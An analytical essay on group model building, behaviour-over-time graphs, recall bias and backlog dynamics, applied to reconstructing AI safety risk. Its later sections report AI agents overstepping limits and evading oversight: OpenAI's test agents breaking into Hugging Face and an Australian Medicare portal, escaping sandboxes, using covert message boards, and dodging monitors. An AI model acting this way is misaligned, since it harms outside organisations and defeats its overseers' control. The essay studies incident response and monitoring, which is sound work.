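Scott's *Mechanisms for Understanding Mental Model Change in Group Model Building* followed up four groups, 52 middle managers and specialists in all, who had met to plan how to carry out a new strategy. Each group met twice, for three hours and then two. They defined the problem, chose the main variables and sketched how these had changed over time. Then they drew a causal map with feedback loops and decided where to act. The organisation changed soon afterwards, and for a year nobody acted on the conclusions or discussed them. This was useful for research because nothing had reinforced what the participants learned.

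The workshops changed what people thought should be done. Of the actions participants preferred afterwards, only 15% were ones they had preferred before, while 47% came from other participants and 38% were new ideas that arose during the modelling. People's views also became more alike, and the changes lasted at least a year. In Scott's follow-up with 30 of the participants, they mostly talked about being heard and about looking at a shared picture that anyone could alter.

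The study had no control group, and people are not very good at knowing what changed their minds. Ten of the 30 had since been to other workshops with the same facilitator and couldn't always say which one they were remembering. Even so, a change that people still report a year later is more than politeness on the day of the workshop.

*An analysis of participants' introductory experience with causal loop diagrams* (Connolly and Doole, 2024) reports similar reactions from two workshops on water management in New Zealand. In a survey and interviews, participants said the process was refreshing, brought people together and improved their shared understanding of the issue. Some also wanted numbers to go with the map. These self-reports are better evidence of how the workshops felt than of what people learned.

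### Agreement and accuracy

A forceful manager can get a workshop to agree on a map without any evidence, so agreement afterwards should not be treated as evidence that the map is right. If five people who have never discussed a problem draw the same arrow, that is some evidence for the arrow, because something real may have led them all to notice it. But if one person draws it and persuades the other four, the group has only slightly more evidence than that person had alone.

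One of Scott's participants complained that nobody could check at the end whether the group had got it right, and another that the process "doesn't help distinguish between good ideas and dumb ones". When participants judged conclusions from workshops they hadn't attended, they showed no general preference for them. This may be because outsiders needed to hear the reasoning, or because taking part is what convinces people. A group could produce a wrong map and still meet the five conditions behind the method's success listed in *Explaining how group model building supports enduring agreement* (Scott, 2017): a structured task, a tangible product, a picture of the system's complexity, visible causal links, and a product that participants can easily change.

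To address this, a company can collect individual maps before the workshop and keep them, so that an auditor can see which arrows people drew independently. It can also test arrows against records. If the safety lead is right about the third arrow in her map, models that had fewer hours of testing should have had more incidents after launch, other things being equal. This test would require enough launches to compare, and some allowance for people using riskier models differently.

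Sometimes a group maps its own beliefs without interviewing anyone. In 2026 a team at AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme, built a simulation of AI governance that links AI progress to public harm, public anger and regulation. The team began with its own informal stories about these feedback loops, looked for research that supported or challenged them, and turned them into equations. The model mostly encodes the beliefs of the team, which openly acknowledged this and was interested in limiting AI capabilities, so it isn't evidence of what people at AI companies or regulators think. The team found that writing its beliefs as equations exposed assumptions it hadn't noticed. But because the team reconsidered the model's logic whenever a result seemed implausible, the model is unlikely to show that the team's intuitions are wrong.

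### Getting a language model to draw the map

Coding by hand is slow, and language models can now do much of it. Schoenberg, Girard and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can AI Build SD Models?*, tested 11 of them on turning text into causal maps and on following instructions about what the map should contain. ("SD" is system dynamics, the study of how feedback loops and accumulations make things change over time.) The best model scored 92.9% overall, and OpenAI's o1 translated every causal statement correctly. GPT-4o found all the links but struggled with plus signs when quantities were falling, the same mistake beginners make. A single wrong sign turns an amplifying loop into a counteracting one.

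Leitch (2026), in *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants*, ran a larger set of 53 tests. A model passed a test only if its variables, arrows and signs all matched the reference answer. Eight models that run on their developers' servers passed between 75% and 89% of the tests, so they failed somewhere between one in nine and one in four. They did much better on some tasks than on others:

| Task | Tests | Passes per model |
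| --- | --- | --- |
| Turn a written description into a map | 24 | 21 to 24 |
| Obey instructions about the map's size and contents | 18 | 11 to 16 |
| Add to an existing map without losing anything | 8 | 1 to 8 |
| Reason about indirect effects and loops | 3 | 0 to 2 |

When the instructions set a maximum size for the map, these models added incorrect links in 33% of the tests. All the models had trouble when a cause worked through a step that the text only implied. When Leitch asked models that ran on a local computer to extend a map, they also dropped old arrows and invented new ones that closed loops. Anyone hoping to find loops should be especially suspicious of these new arrows.

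The models in these tests are no longer the best available, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes. But the tests used tidy written passages, while people in interviews contradict themselves and trail off. Strict matching can also count a harmless difference in wording as a failure. The more forgiving scoring scheme in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) separates strong matches from weak ones and records whether a model's variable is broader or narrower than the one in the reference map. Broader variables can make a risk map much less useful. If a model uses "safety effort" for both testing and incident work, the map can't show the safety lead's main complaint, that one takes people from the other.

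Human coders also disagree with each other. Laarits and colleagues found that their language model's readings of the Federal Reserve transcripts matched those of human coders about as well as the humans' readings matched one another, and sometimes better. It makes sense for the model to propose arrows, each with a supporting quotation, and for a person to check them. This will catch most invented arrows but not missing ones, so someone should also code a few transcripts from scratch and compare the results.

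Confidentiality is also a problem. An auditor who has promised it to an AI company's staff would risk breaking that promise by pasting their complaints into the company's own product. The best local model in Leitch's tests, a version of the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, ran on a powerful desktop computer, so the auditor could keep the transcripts in the office. It passed 77% of the tests but managed only one of the eight updates to an existing map.

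### What maps leave out

In the 1970s the political scientist Robert Axelrod and his colleagues used documents and records of discussions to map how political leaders reasoned. The maps contained hardly any loops. Leaders considered a policy's good and bad consequences, but rarely how those consequences would affect the situation that had prompted the policy. An executive who reasons this way might see that a faster release brings in customers and leaves less time for testing, but not that the resulting incidents will delay the next release.

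Axelrod's finding may reflect the material as well as the leaders. Someone arguing for a policy lists what it will achieve and has little reason to describe how it might backfire. The finding is also not universal, since maps of how policymakers in South Korea and Malaysia understood the 1997 economic crisis did contain loops. Coders can also find loops that the speakers didn't describe. Those trained in system dynamics expect loops, and with a few generous readings they can find one in almost any transcript. If every loop in a company's map depends on an arrow backed by a weak quotation, the coder probably added the loops.

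Maps are even worse at representing time. Sterman (2002), in *All models are wrong*, says that understanding a complex system requires a grasp of feedback, stocks and flows, time delays and nonlinearity. Of these, an ordinary causal map shows only feedback. Some coders mark a delay with a short line across an arrow, but the line doesn't show whether executives hear about an incident within a day or in a quarterly summary.

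Accumulations cause a subtler problem. Most readers will take a plus arrow from "incidents opened per week" to "backlog" to mean that the backlog shrinks if fewer incidents are opened. But if the team used to open 12 a week, now opens 10, and closes 8, the backlog still grows by two every week. The arrow is correct by the careful definition, since the backlog is smaller than it would otherwise have been, but a manager glancing at the map may well conclude that the problem is going away. Drawing the backlog as a box with one flow in and another out, much as El Halabi and colleagues did for the recyclers' workforce, makes this mistake harder to make, but someone then has to find out the weekly numbers, which the people interviewed often don't know.

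## Reconstructing how risk changed over time

A behaviour-over-time graph shows how one quantity rose, fell or levelled off, with time along the bottom. The safety lead at the invented AI company could easily use one to show how long the executives' concern lasts, which her causal map left out. The line would jump in a bad month and sink back over the next few. *Using Behavior Over Time Graphs to Spur Systems Thinking* (Calancie, Anderson and colleagues, 2018) recommends these graphs to public health workers as a way to get people talking about complicated problems.

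### Drawing and comparing the curves

The facilitator first chooses a variable. As on a causal map, it has to be something that can rise or fall, such as "incidents open for more than a month". CEE India's *Behaviour over Time Graphs*, a guide for teachers, suggests looking for underlying trends rather than events. It allows soft variables as well as hard ones, and how worried the executives are would be a soft one.

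Soft variables need a carefully defined scale. In *Use of systems thinking and adapted group model building methods*, a study of how older adults with type 1 diabetes use glucose monitors, the facilitators told participants that a scale from low to high would do. Everyone can draw a graph on such a scale, but one person's "high" may be another's "normal". Starbuck and Mezias (1996), in *Opening Pandora's Box*, point out that a manager used to 3% growth might call 10% "dynamic", while one used to 30% might call it "static". They suggest tying the points on a scale to behaviour. On a scale of the executives' concern about safety, zero might mean that nobody mentions safety in the weekly meeting, and ten that the executives would delay a launch.

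The graph should begin well before the earliest date anyone gives for the start of the trouble. If it begins on the day of the first known incident, it won't show what normal looked like.

Each person then draws the line alone, marks the events that bent it and writes a reason beside each bend. Some facilitators skip this step. *Using Group Model Building to Describe the System Driving Unhealthy Eating* describes Caribbean workshops where facilitators showed participants a graph of the problem, and everyone agreed that unhealthy eating had been increasing. This saves time when nobody disputes the trend. At an AI company, people may disagree about the trend itself, and few employees will contradict a curve that a consultant has already put on the screen.

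Drawing the graphs doesn't have to take long. *Scriptapedia* (Hovmand, Rouwette and colleagues, 2011) describes group model building workshops that run in planned segments of ten or fifteen minutes, with graphs over time coming soon after the opening exercises.

Once everyone has finished, the facilitator puts the curves on the same axes and asks about the differences, including whether the rise began in the same month and whether the line is still rising today. The facilitator shows the records, such as the dates on which the team opened and closed each incident, only after this discussion, because people who have seen the official chart tend to copy it.

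When an engineer's curve disagrees with the incident record, the record can be wrong. If a company installs a better monitor, the number of logged incidents will jump even though nothing has become more dangerous. The engineer may have drawn a flat line because she knows this. The facilitator should ask her before correcting the line, and keep the original either way.

### What a curve adds to a list of causes

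The engineer and the executive might both attribute the backlog to more capable agents and too few investigators. But the engineer might draw a line that has climbed steadily since last autumn, while the executive draws a flat one with a bump in June, when two investigators were on leave. The engineer then expects the backlog to keep growing even if nothing else goes wrong, and will want to hire people. The executive thinks the problem is already over and will want to arrange better holiday cover. The facilitator can make the disagreement testable by asking each of them to add a dotted line for the next six months.

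Curves also show whether a supposed cause came before its effect. Suppose the safety lead blames incidents on short testing, but draws incidents rising in February and testing falling in April. By her dates, the cuts in testing can't have started the rise. She may have a date wrong, or the loop may have started with a run of incidents that took her testers away. Her list of causes wouldn't have shown this, because it has no dates.

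When people are asked what went wrong, they mostly name events, such as a launch, a resignation or an outage. This can miss a slow build-up of risk, which may not involve any notable event. The American broadcaster WGBH recommends graphs of change over time to teachers because they shift attention from single events to changing patterns.

### How well managers remember

Reconstructing past risk depends on memory. Golden (1992), in *The Past Is the Past or Is It*, asked chief executives to describe their firms' current strategies, and two years later asked them to recall those strategies. In 58% of cases the second account disagreed with the first, which Golden had validated. The errors seemed systematic. Golden suggested that the executives had forgotten, or that they were casting their past behaviour in a better light.

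Miller, Cardinal and Glick (1997), in *Retrospective reports in organizational research*, re-examined the study and found the situation "not so dire". They argued that recollections are usable if the measure used to collect them is reliable and valid enough. The 58% may therefore partly reflect problems with the measure. If, for example, the categories were so vague that a quarter of executives would change their answer when asked the same question twice in a week, much of the disagreement would come from the question and not from two years of forgetting.

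Golden (1997), in *Further remarks on retrospective accounts in organizational and strategic management research*, replied that Miller and colleagues had not fully represented his research and had compared it with studies too different from it. He added that researchers had not stopped using recollections, though they had perhaps become more careful. Miller and colleagues also warn against using retrospective reports indiscriminately, so the two sides disagree less than the exchange suggests.

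A firm's strategy is partly a matter of interpretation, so people may answer plainer questions more accurately, such as whether the team hired its fourth investigator before or after the spring launch. Starbuck and Mezias distinguish between questions about facts, questions about interpretations, and questions that have no factual answer. "How many incidents were open in March?" is the first kind, "Was the backlog bad in March?" is the second, and "How much risk did the backlog add?" is probably the third. Huber and Power (1985), in *Retrospective reports of strategic‐level managers*, wrote guidelines for making managers' recollections more accurate because they found that researchers relied heavily on such recollections but had hardly examined the method.

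Some managers also misjudge the present, so even accurate recall would later reproduce their mistakes. Starbuck and Mezias review two studies from the 1970s that compared managers' views of how stable their markets were with figures from company accounts and industry statistics. In one, with 102 managers from 22 firms, the correlations ran from −0.29 to +0.07 (zero means no relationship). In the other, with 51 heads of divisions in a single conglomerate, they ran from −0.24 to +0.21. But both research teams doubted their questionnaires, and the second also doubted its "objective" figures, so it is hard to say how much of the mismatch was due to the managers' errors.

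Starbuck and Mezias then tried a study of their own. A lecture slide, *My own efforts to study the accuracy of perceptions*, gives results for a group of executive MBA students. About 35% of them were within 11% of the right figure, another 35% were too low by at least three quarters, and 24% gave answers between 3 and 49 times too high. Experience in the job did not reduce the errors. In one very large firm, between 40% and 80% of the answers were "I don't know", which is much safer than a confident wrong number. In *Studying the Accuracy of Managers' Perceptions* (2003), Mezias and Starbuck still knew of only a few studies on the subject, so these percentages should not be applied to AI companies as they stand.

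An older review that Starbuck and Mezias describe found that members of the same firm disagreed so strongly about its structure and culture that their average answer meant little, and that those higher up generally saw the firm more favourably. This may be the most relevant finding for risk, since a reconstruction based only on senior people's curves will probably show too little risk.

Averaging can help with some errors. Starbuck and Mezias cite several cases in which the average of many estimates was quite accurate although almost every individual was wrong. Suppose each of *n* people remembers the size of last year's backlog with a shared error *b*, which is the same for everyone, plus a personal error with variance σ² that is independent of everyone else's. The expected squared error of their average is

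*b*² + σ²/*n*.

If 25 people each misremember the backlog by about 10 incidents, independently of one another, their average will be off by only about 2. But if everyone also remembers the backlog as 15 incidents smaller than it was, the average will be about 15 too low, however many people take part.

### Remembering with the ending in mind

A famous accident produces this sort of shared error because everyone knows how it ended. People who know an outcome tend to think it was more predictable than it was, which is called hindsight bias.

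The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff ran the classic experiments in the 1970s. In one, people read an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible outcomes. Fischhoff told one group nothing about what had happened, and told each of the other groups that a different outcome had occurred. People who were told an outcome rated it as more likely than the first group did, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it.

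In another experiment, before President Nixon visited Beijing and Moscow in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students how likely various outcomes were. They later asked the same students to recall their answers. When students believed something had happened, they tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they had. Like Golden, Fischhoff and Beyth compared people's recollections with what the same people had recorded earlier. But the students had no firm or career to protect, so people can misremember their past beliefs even without a motive.

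An employee who says after an accident that she had been worried for months may be sincere but wrong. The best protection against this error is a risk curve she drew before the accident. If a company asks a few people to sketch the same graph every quarter and keeps the dated sketches, it will have better evidence than their memories.

### What people at OpenAI knew, and when

The break-in at Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing lasted from 11 to 13 July 2026. On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Readers can use the two documents to reconstruct much of what people inside the company knew at each stage.

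| Date in 2026 | Who | What they knew or did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | An internal team | Saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of agents reaching the internet when they were not supposed to |
| 27 June | On-call responders | Traced a security alert to agents in a cybersecurity evaluation, and advised that it did not need to stop |
| 5 to 7 July | Incident responders and their leaders | Found a serious compromise of an internal service after an outage, rebuilt the service and let evaluations resume |
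| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer | Asked Hugging Face whether the breach it had just announced affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | Security responders | Received another alert, traced it to the same kind of evaluation and began shutting the evaluation down |
| 20 July | Investigators | Found evidence linking OpenAI's agents to the Hugging Face breach, and told Hugging Face |

OpenAI made its involvement public on 21 July, about eight weeks after the first observation and a week after the break-in had ended. For three of those days, OpenAI staff knew about the breach only as a possible threat to their own data.

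The entry for early July is the most telling. OpenAI writes in its technical report that the existence of the message board, and the significance of the agents' communicating, "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response at that time". Yet two groups in the company already knew that agents were using a message board. The internal team had seen message-board activity in late May, and by the company's own account the responders of 27 June had traced their alert to agents using such a board.

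Much of the press missed this. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI itself knew about the activity in late May. Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, also attribute the knowledge to the company, though they add that an internal team spotted the activity. OpenAI's own wording supports only the narrower claim that one team had observed it. That might well count as the company knowing if the question is who to blame, but it plainly doesn't if the question is why nobody acted.

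### The curve each group might have drawn

Nobody has published behaviour-over-time graphs from OpenAI, so the ones below are guesses based on what each group knew. They plot how far the agents in testing were outside the company's control, on a scale from 0 to 10, from 1 April to 20 July.

If a member of the late-May team had drawn their risk curve at the end of that month, it would have shown low risk with a sudden jump at the end. How the curve continued after that would depend on whether anyone had told the team about a fix.

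The staff on call on 27 June would probably have drawn a low line with a small bump that came back down the same day, because they had investigated, found an explanation and decided that the evaluation could go on.

The leaders on 7 July had far more to worry about. Their line would have risen sharply on 5 July, then fallen nearly to zero because the team had rebuilt the service and blocked the weaknesses it knew of. An anonymous employee expressed this view to TIME, according to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*: "Models have broken out of sandboxes before, and we always try to patch them." A sandbox is the sealed-off environment in which a model runs during a test. Someone who thinks this way will draw risk as a series of spikes, with the line falling after each patch.

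The investigators of 20 July, who had all the evidence, would have drawn one line rising from May onwards, with the earlier bumps as points along it. If anyone had overlaid the first three curves on 7 July, they would have seen three warnings in about six weeks, involving much the same behaviour. That might have been enough to suggest a rising line without any new information about the agents.

The groups' lists of causes would have differed much less, because every group could have named capable agents, hard tasks and weak points in the software.

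The investigators' curve is vulnerable to hindsight because they draw it knowing what happened on 11 July. Members of the May and June groups would have the same knowledge if an auditor interviewed them now. Someone from the May team looks better if the team was alarmed at the time, and an on-call engineer looks better if the June alert was ambiguous. Even without these incentives, both would have trouble recalling what they believed before the break-in. OpenAI's own account may have the same problem. When OpenAI writes that the June responders linked the activity to an "improvised message board", it may be using wording from August for something the responders had described less clearly.

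### OpenAI's verdict and its new rules

OpenAI described the early signals differently in two documents published on the same day. In the technical report, it wrote that some of them "could have triggered an earlier response", conceding that things might have gone better. In the summary, it wrote "should have" and acknowledged that weaknesses in how it escalated early signs contributed to the incident, which comes close to admitting fault.

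Both begin "with the benefit of hindsight", but a fair judgement depends on what a sensible person could have concluded at the time. Letting the evaluation continue may have been defensible based on the alert of 27 June alone. It is much harder to defend if the on-call staff also knew what the team had seen a month earlier, and the published account does not establish whether they did.

The new rules cover both how staff pass on warnings and when they stop a run. OpenAI is adding a protocol to its incident plan that defines which behaviours staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who can pause a run or approve restarting it. It covers problems that employees notice as well as automatic alerts, so it should apply to a case like the late-May observation. For the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the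 alert is false. This makes pausing the default, whereas on 27 June the evaluation kept running because nobody saw a need to stop it. The rule's effect will largely depend on which alerts OpenAI counts as severe, since the June responders did not treat theirs as an emergency.

OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring of the models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate deserves some caution, because OpenAI used what it had learned from this incident to improve the monitors for its retrospective reviews. An alert also only helps if people act on it, and OpenAI already had an alert two weeks before the break-in.

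### What outsiders made of the account

The harshest criticism came from security specialists. In *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), Jake Williams, an expert at the security firm IANS, argues that OpenAI's security team clearly knew its agents were exploiting the internal service and still failed to add monitoring that would catch them doing it again. He calls this "nothing short of negligence". Williams also knew how the incident ended, but his argument depends little on that, because the responders had found the compromise by 5 July and a second attempt was an obvious thing to watch for.

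Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the technical report includes essentially none of OpenAI employees' reasoning. This is the biggest gap for anyone trying to reconstruct how the company saw the risk, because an outsider can't tell whether the on-call staff thought the agents were safely contained, had grown used to this sort of thing, or were worried but didn't feel able to stop a run.

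Some evidence points to overload. According to The Decoder, four people familiar with OpenAI's training told Reuters that the company often runs several evaluations at once, which produce so much data that employees sometimes struggle to keep up. They spoke anonymously and described the general situation, so their account may not explain what happened on 27 June.

No independent review covers the early warnings. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked Redwood Research and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Their 91-page analysis therefore starts after the late-May observation, the June alert and the rebuilding of the service. The public depends mainly on OpenAI to learn what its staff knew in those weeks.

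Even simple dates need checking against records. According to The Decoder, Reuters and Hugging Face's co-founder Thomas Wolf said in July that Hugging Face and OpenAI first communicated around 20 July. According to OpenAI's report, the company contacted Hugging Face on 17 July. Both dates may be right if Wolf meant the first conversation about OpenAI's own agents rather than a routine question from a customer.

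OpenAI's technical report ends with a table of key events that gives the times of many of the agents' actions to the minute. The table omits what the internal team saw in late May and the alert of 27 June. To add them, an auditor would need the team's messages from May and the on-call notes from June, as written before people knew what would happen.

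## Build-ups that people miss, from open incidents to shrinking test coverage

A behaviour-over-time graph can only show what somebody noticed. People notice a launch or a break-in but may miss a backlog that grows by three incidents a day, or a set of tests that slowly falls behind the models it should cover. Both are accumulations, which people often misjudge even with all the numbers in front of them.

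### The arithmetic of a backlog

An unresolved incident is a recorded safety event whose cause or remedy nobody has settled. Next week's number of unresolved incidents equals this week's, plus those opened during the week, minus those closed:

*B*ₜ₊₁ = *B*ₜ + *O*ₜ − *C*ₜ.

Suppose an AI company opens 120 incidents a week and closes 100. The backlog grows by 20 a week, so after 26 weeks it has grown by 520. A manager whose weekly report gives only the number closed will see 100 every time and will probably think the team is keeping up.

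Now suppose openings fall to 110 a week. The backlog still grows by 10 a week, although the rise in closures from 83% of openings to 91% looks like progress. To clear the 520 over the next 26 weeks, the team would have to close 130 a week.

If the backlog began at zero and has grown to 520 open incidents, a team that closes 100 a week in order will take about 5.2 weeks to reach a new one. After another 26 weeks with 110 opened and 100 closed each week, the backlog is 780 and the wait is 7.8 weeks. The engineer's team at the invented company closes the easy incidents first, so an easy one might wait a day and a strange one might wait indefinitely.

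An incident joins the backlog when somebody records it, which may be long after it happened. Incidents that nobody has found yet accumulate separately in the company's logs. A company can therefore shrink its backlog by not looking for them, and when it starts searching old logs, its backlog can grow sharply even though its knowledge is improving.

### How badly people judge accumulations

Booth Sweeney and Sterman (2000), in *Bathtub Dynamics*, gave students at MIT's business school a graph of the water flowing into and out of a bathtub, and asked them to draw how the amount of water in it changed. In the easier version, the tub starts with 100 litres and drains at 50 litres a minute, while the inflow switches every four minutes between 75 and 25. The amount therefore climbs in a straight line to 200 litres, falls back to 100, and repeats. Students scored 77% on average. When the inflow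 rose and fell gradually, the average was 48%. Many students drew a line for the water with the same shape as the inflow.

*Why Don't Well-Educated Adults Understand Accumulation?* (Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman, 2009) reports a test that needs hardly any drawing or arithmetic. Participants saw a graph of how many people entered and left a department store in each of 30 minutes. More than nine in ten participants could say when the most people entered and when the most left. Fewer than half could say when the most people were in the store, and only about three in ten could say when the fewest were.

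The store is fullest when the two lines cross, because until then more people are entering than leaving. A common wrong answer was the minute with the biggest gap between the lines, which is when the store is filling fastest. Cronin and colleagues call this sort of mistake the correlation heuristic, the assumption that an accumulation follows the pattern of its flows. Someone who reasons this way will expect the backlog to fall when openings drop from 120 to 110.

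To improve performance, the team simplified the data, presented them in other ways, changed the setting, and gave people feedback and a reason to answer correctly. Performance stayed poor, and the team concluded that the cause was neither difficulty reading graphs nor a lack of motivation.

Later researchers have challenged how general this is. Hämäläinen, Luoma and Saarinen (2013), in *On the Importance of Behavioral Operational Research*, got opposite results by changing how they described the situation, worded the questions and drew the graphs. Fischer and Gonzalez (2016), in *Making Sense of Dynamic Systems*, tested 148 people and found fewer errors when the format drew attention to the system as a whole instead of its separate parts. So the original error rates may partly reflect a graph that draws attention to peaks. The errors still matter to safety teams, because a typical dashboard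 of incidents opened and closed each week is much the same graph. The easiest remedy is to plot the backlog itself, so that nobody has to infer it.

It is better for an interviewer to ask how many incidents are open today and how many were open six months ago than to ask whether incidents are going up or down. The second question could mean the number of new incidents each week or the total still open, so two people who answer it differently may both be right.

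### When small interruptions pile up

The backlog example assumes that the team closes 100 incidents a week however many are waiting. In practice, a long queue can affect how well people work. Rudolph and Repenning (2002), in *Disaster Dynamics*, built a mathematical model of a group that faces a stream of small, familiar interruptions to its plans. The interruptions accumulate until somebody deals with them. A moderate number puts people under useful pressure, so they resolve interruptions faster. Beyond a certain point, this counteracting loop gives way to an amplifying one, in which stress slows people down, the pile grows, and the larger pile adds to the stress.

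Rudolph and Repenning drew on earlier studies of disasters, including the collision of two Boeing 747s on a runway in Tenerife in 1977, which killed 583 people. The crews and controllers were dealing with a diversion from another airport, a crowded airfield, fog, and a limit on how long one crew could stay on duty. Crews and controllers regularly handle each of these problems, but seldom all at once.

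An invented formula with the same kind of hump shows how this tipping works. Suppose a team with *B* open incidents closes

*C* = *B*(400 − *B*) / 400

of them a week. It closes the most, 100, when 200 are open. If 75 new incidents arrive each week, the backlog settles at 100, where closures are also 75. A sudden extra 150 incidents would take the backlog to 250, where the team closes about 94 a week and gradually recovers. But an extra 250 would take it to 350, where the team closes only about 44 a week. The backlog then keeps growing, even though new incidents are arriving no faster than before. The tipping point is 300.

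If arrivals rise to 96 a week, the team can still cope, but the backlog now settles at 160 and the tipping point falls to 240. The largest burst the team can absorb therefore drops from 200 incidents to 80. In both cases the weekly report shows the team closing everything that arrives, so a manager couldn't tell from it that more than half of the safety margin has gone.

Once a group is past the tipping point, it won't recover if arrivals only return to their normal rate. Somebody has to cut arrivals well below that rate, perhaps by stopping the work that generates them, or bring in people who are not already overwhelmed.

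The model shows that ordinary interruptions could cause a collapse without any single dramatic event, but it can't show where the tipping point is for a real incident team. The analogy with a cockpit is also limited, because a company with a growing backlog usually has weeks in which to hire, while pilots have minutes. But new investigators would need training from the same people who are working through the backlog.

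### The capability trap

A group can also get into trouble while its results are improving. In *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (2001), Repenning and Sterman describe the "capability trap". A team's output depends on the hours it spends producing and how much it produces per hour. Output per hour depends on the team's capability, meaning the condition of its equipment, skills and procedures. Capability builds up through maintenance and training and declines through wear and tear.

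Suppose a team works 40 hours a week, spending 36 on production and 4 on maintenance. If it drops the maintenance and spends all 40 hours on production, its output rises at once from 36 units to 40. If its capability then decays by 2% a week, output is still about 36.2 units after five weeks, slightly above where it started, but it drops to about 35.4 after six and continues to fall. A manager who judges the change after a month will think it was a good idea.

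By the time output falls, the team has less time for maintenance, because it must work longer to meet the same target. To recover, it must move hours from production to maintenance when output is already low, so results get worse before they get better. *Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors* (2002), Repenning and Sterman's study of two improvement programmes at an American carmaker, adds that managers tend to blame the workers. When the managers apply more pressure, workers cut corners and output rises for a while, so the managers conclude that the workers had been slacking.

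The safety lead's testers at the invented company might spend part of each week updating old tests, checking that the monitors still work and writing down what they learned from the last incident. If they stop, they can test the next model faster. The only change anyone sees in the release schedule will be an improvement, until a model passes an outdated test that it should have failed.

### More tests and less coverage

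Evaluation coverage is the share of the behaviours and conditions needing a safety test that have a current, informative one:

coverage = needs with a current, informative test / all needs.

Suppose a company has identified 100 such needs and has tests for 80 of them. The number of tests grows by 10% a quarter. The number of needs grows by 25% a quarter, because new models can do more things and people use them in more places. After a year there are 80 × 1.1⁴ ≈ 117 tests and 100 × 1.25⁴ ≈ 244 needs, so coverage has fallen from 80% to about 48%.

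The company can truthfully announce that it has 46% more tests than a year ago, but in that time the number of needs with no test has risen from 20 to 127. It would have needed 195 tests to keep coverage at 80%.

Both parts of the ratio are hard to measure. A test can drop out of the numerator without anyone deleting it, either because the model has changed or because every new model gets full marks. If 20 of the 117 tests stopped being informative, coverage would fall to about 40%. The denominator depends on a list of what needs testing, so a danger the company never thought of won't count as a gap. Some needs also matter more than others, and a company might sensibly leave a hundred trivial ones untested.

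The list should include uses inside the company, because a company that tests only what it plans to sell would miss models it uses only internally. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that the agent that broke into an Australian government portal in June 2026 was an experimental, internal-only model without the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products.

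### Tens of thousands of incidents

The largest reported backlog of incidents at AI companies came to light in September 2026. Mills (2026) wrote in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Models had escaped sandboxes, set up message boards, hijacked websites and tried to evade monitors. Anonymous sources said the total could grow well beyond tens of thousands.

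The figure sounds worse than it probably is. Some incidents come from tests in which the company was trying to make the model misbehave. The count also includes failed attempts, and most of the incidents are not known to have caused real-world harm. The companies also run their models hundreds of thousands of times or more. If 2% of 500,000 runs went wrong, a company would have 10,000 incidents.

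Incident rates depend heavily on what is counted, as two figures from Anthropic show. Its Claude Opus 5.5 model tried to escape or tamper with a sandbox in 1.5% of runs in two tests, but Anthropic emphasised that the model couldn't complete the tasks without escaping. Anthropic also checked 141,006 test runs of models that could reach the internet and found three break-ins at real companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security*. That is about one run in 47,000. The first rate is roughly 700 times the second, and both are accurate. Counts of such incidents should at least separate provoked from unprovoked misbehaviour, and attempts from successes.

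Even so, an incident from an adversarial test adds to the backlog if somebody has to investigate it. Mills's figure is also the closest public figure to a count of incidents open at one time. It combines several organisations and gives no rates of opening or closing, so it can't show whether the backlog is growing. Reuters, in a report carried by CTech, could not determine how many further incidents OpenAI's investigators had found.

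Companies mostly publish a flow of reports, not a count of the incidents still open. On 16 September 2026 OpenAI released *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports of models misbehaving. NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes* notes that, by OpenAI's account, the six were not a comprehensive list of known or ongoing cases and shouldn't be used to judge how often such things happen. Mother Jones compares them with the tens of thousands of incidents under investigation. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the six reports are detailed case studies and the larger count includes failed attempts in tests.

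The earliest case in the reports dates from October 2025, about eleven months before OpenAI described it publicly. The company acknowledged that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*.

Under the new framework, OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve. More complex cases have no fixed timetable, as Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports. This is reasonable for any single hard investigation, but it creates the same danger as the engineer's habit of closing the easy incidents first. The company could meet every deadline while complex cases, including those that may have harmed outsiders, pile up. OpenAI could address this by publishing how many complex cases are open and how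 old they are.

Public databases have the same limitation. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025) lists 101 new entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, for August to October 2025. Some of the events happened earlier but only surfaced or were processed in those months. The database counts new entries, so it can't show how many of the underlying problems remain unsolved.

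### Eighty-four days

The best-documented case of an incident waiting in a queue is the Australian one. OpenAI's agent, which was researching public spending on medicines, got into a Medicare statistics portal run by the government agency Services Australia. OpenAI told the agency 84 days later, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email*, which counts from 18 June to 10 September. (In Australian time the agent got in early on 19 June, which makes it 83.)

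Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents released to parliament to divide up that time. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after a review of billions of past agent runs. So the incident was in the logs for up to 54 days before anyone at the company recorded it, and the company then knew about it for at least 29 more days without telling the agency.

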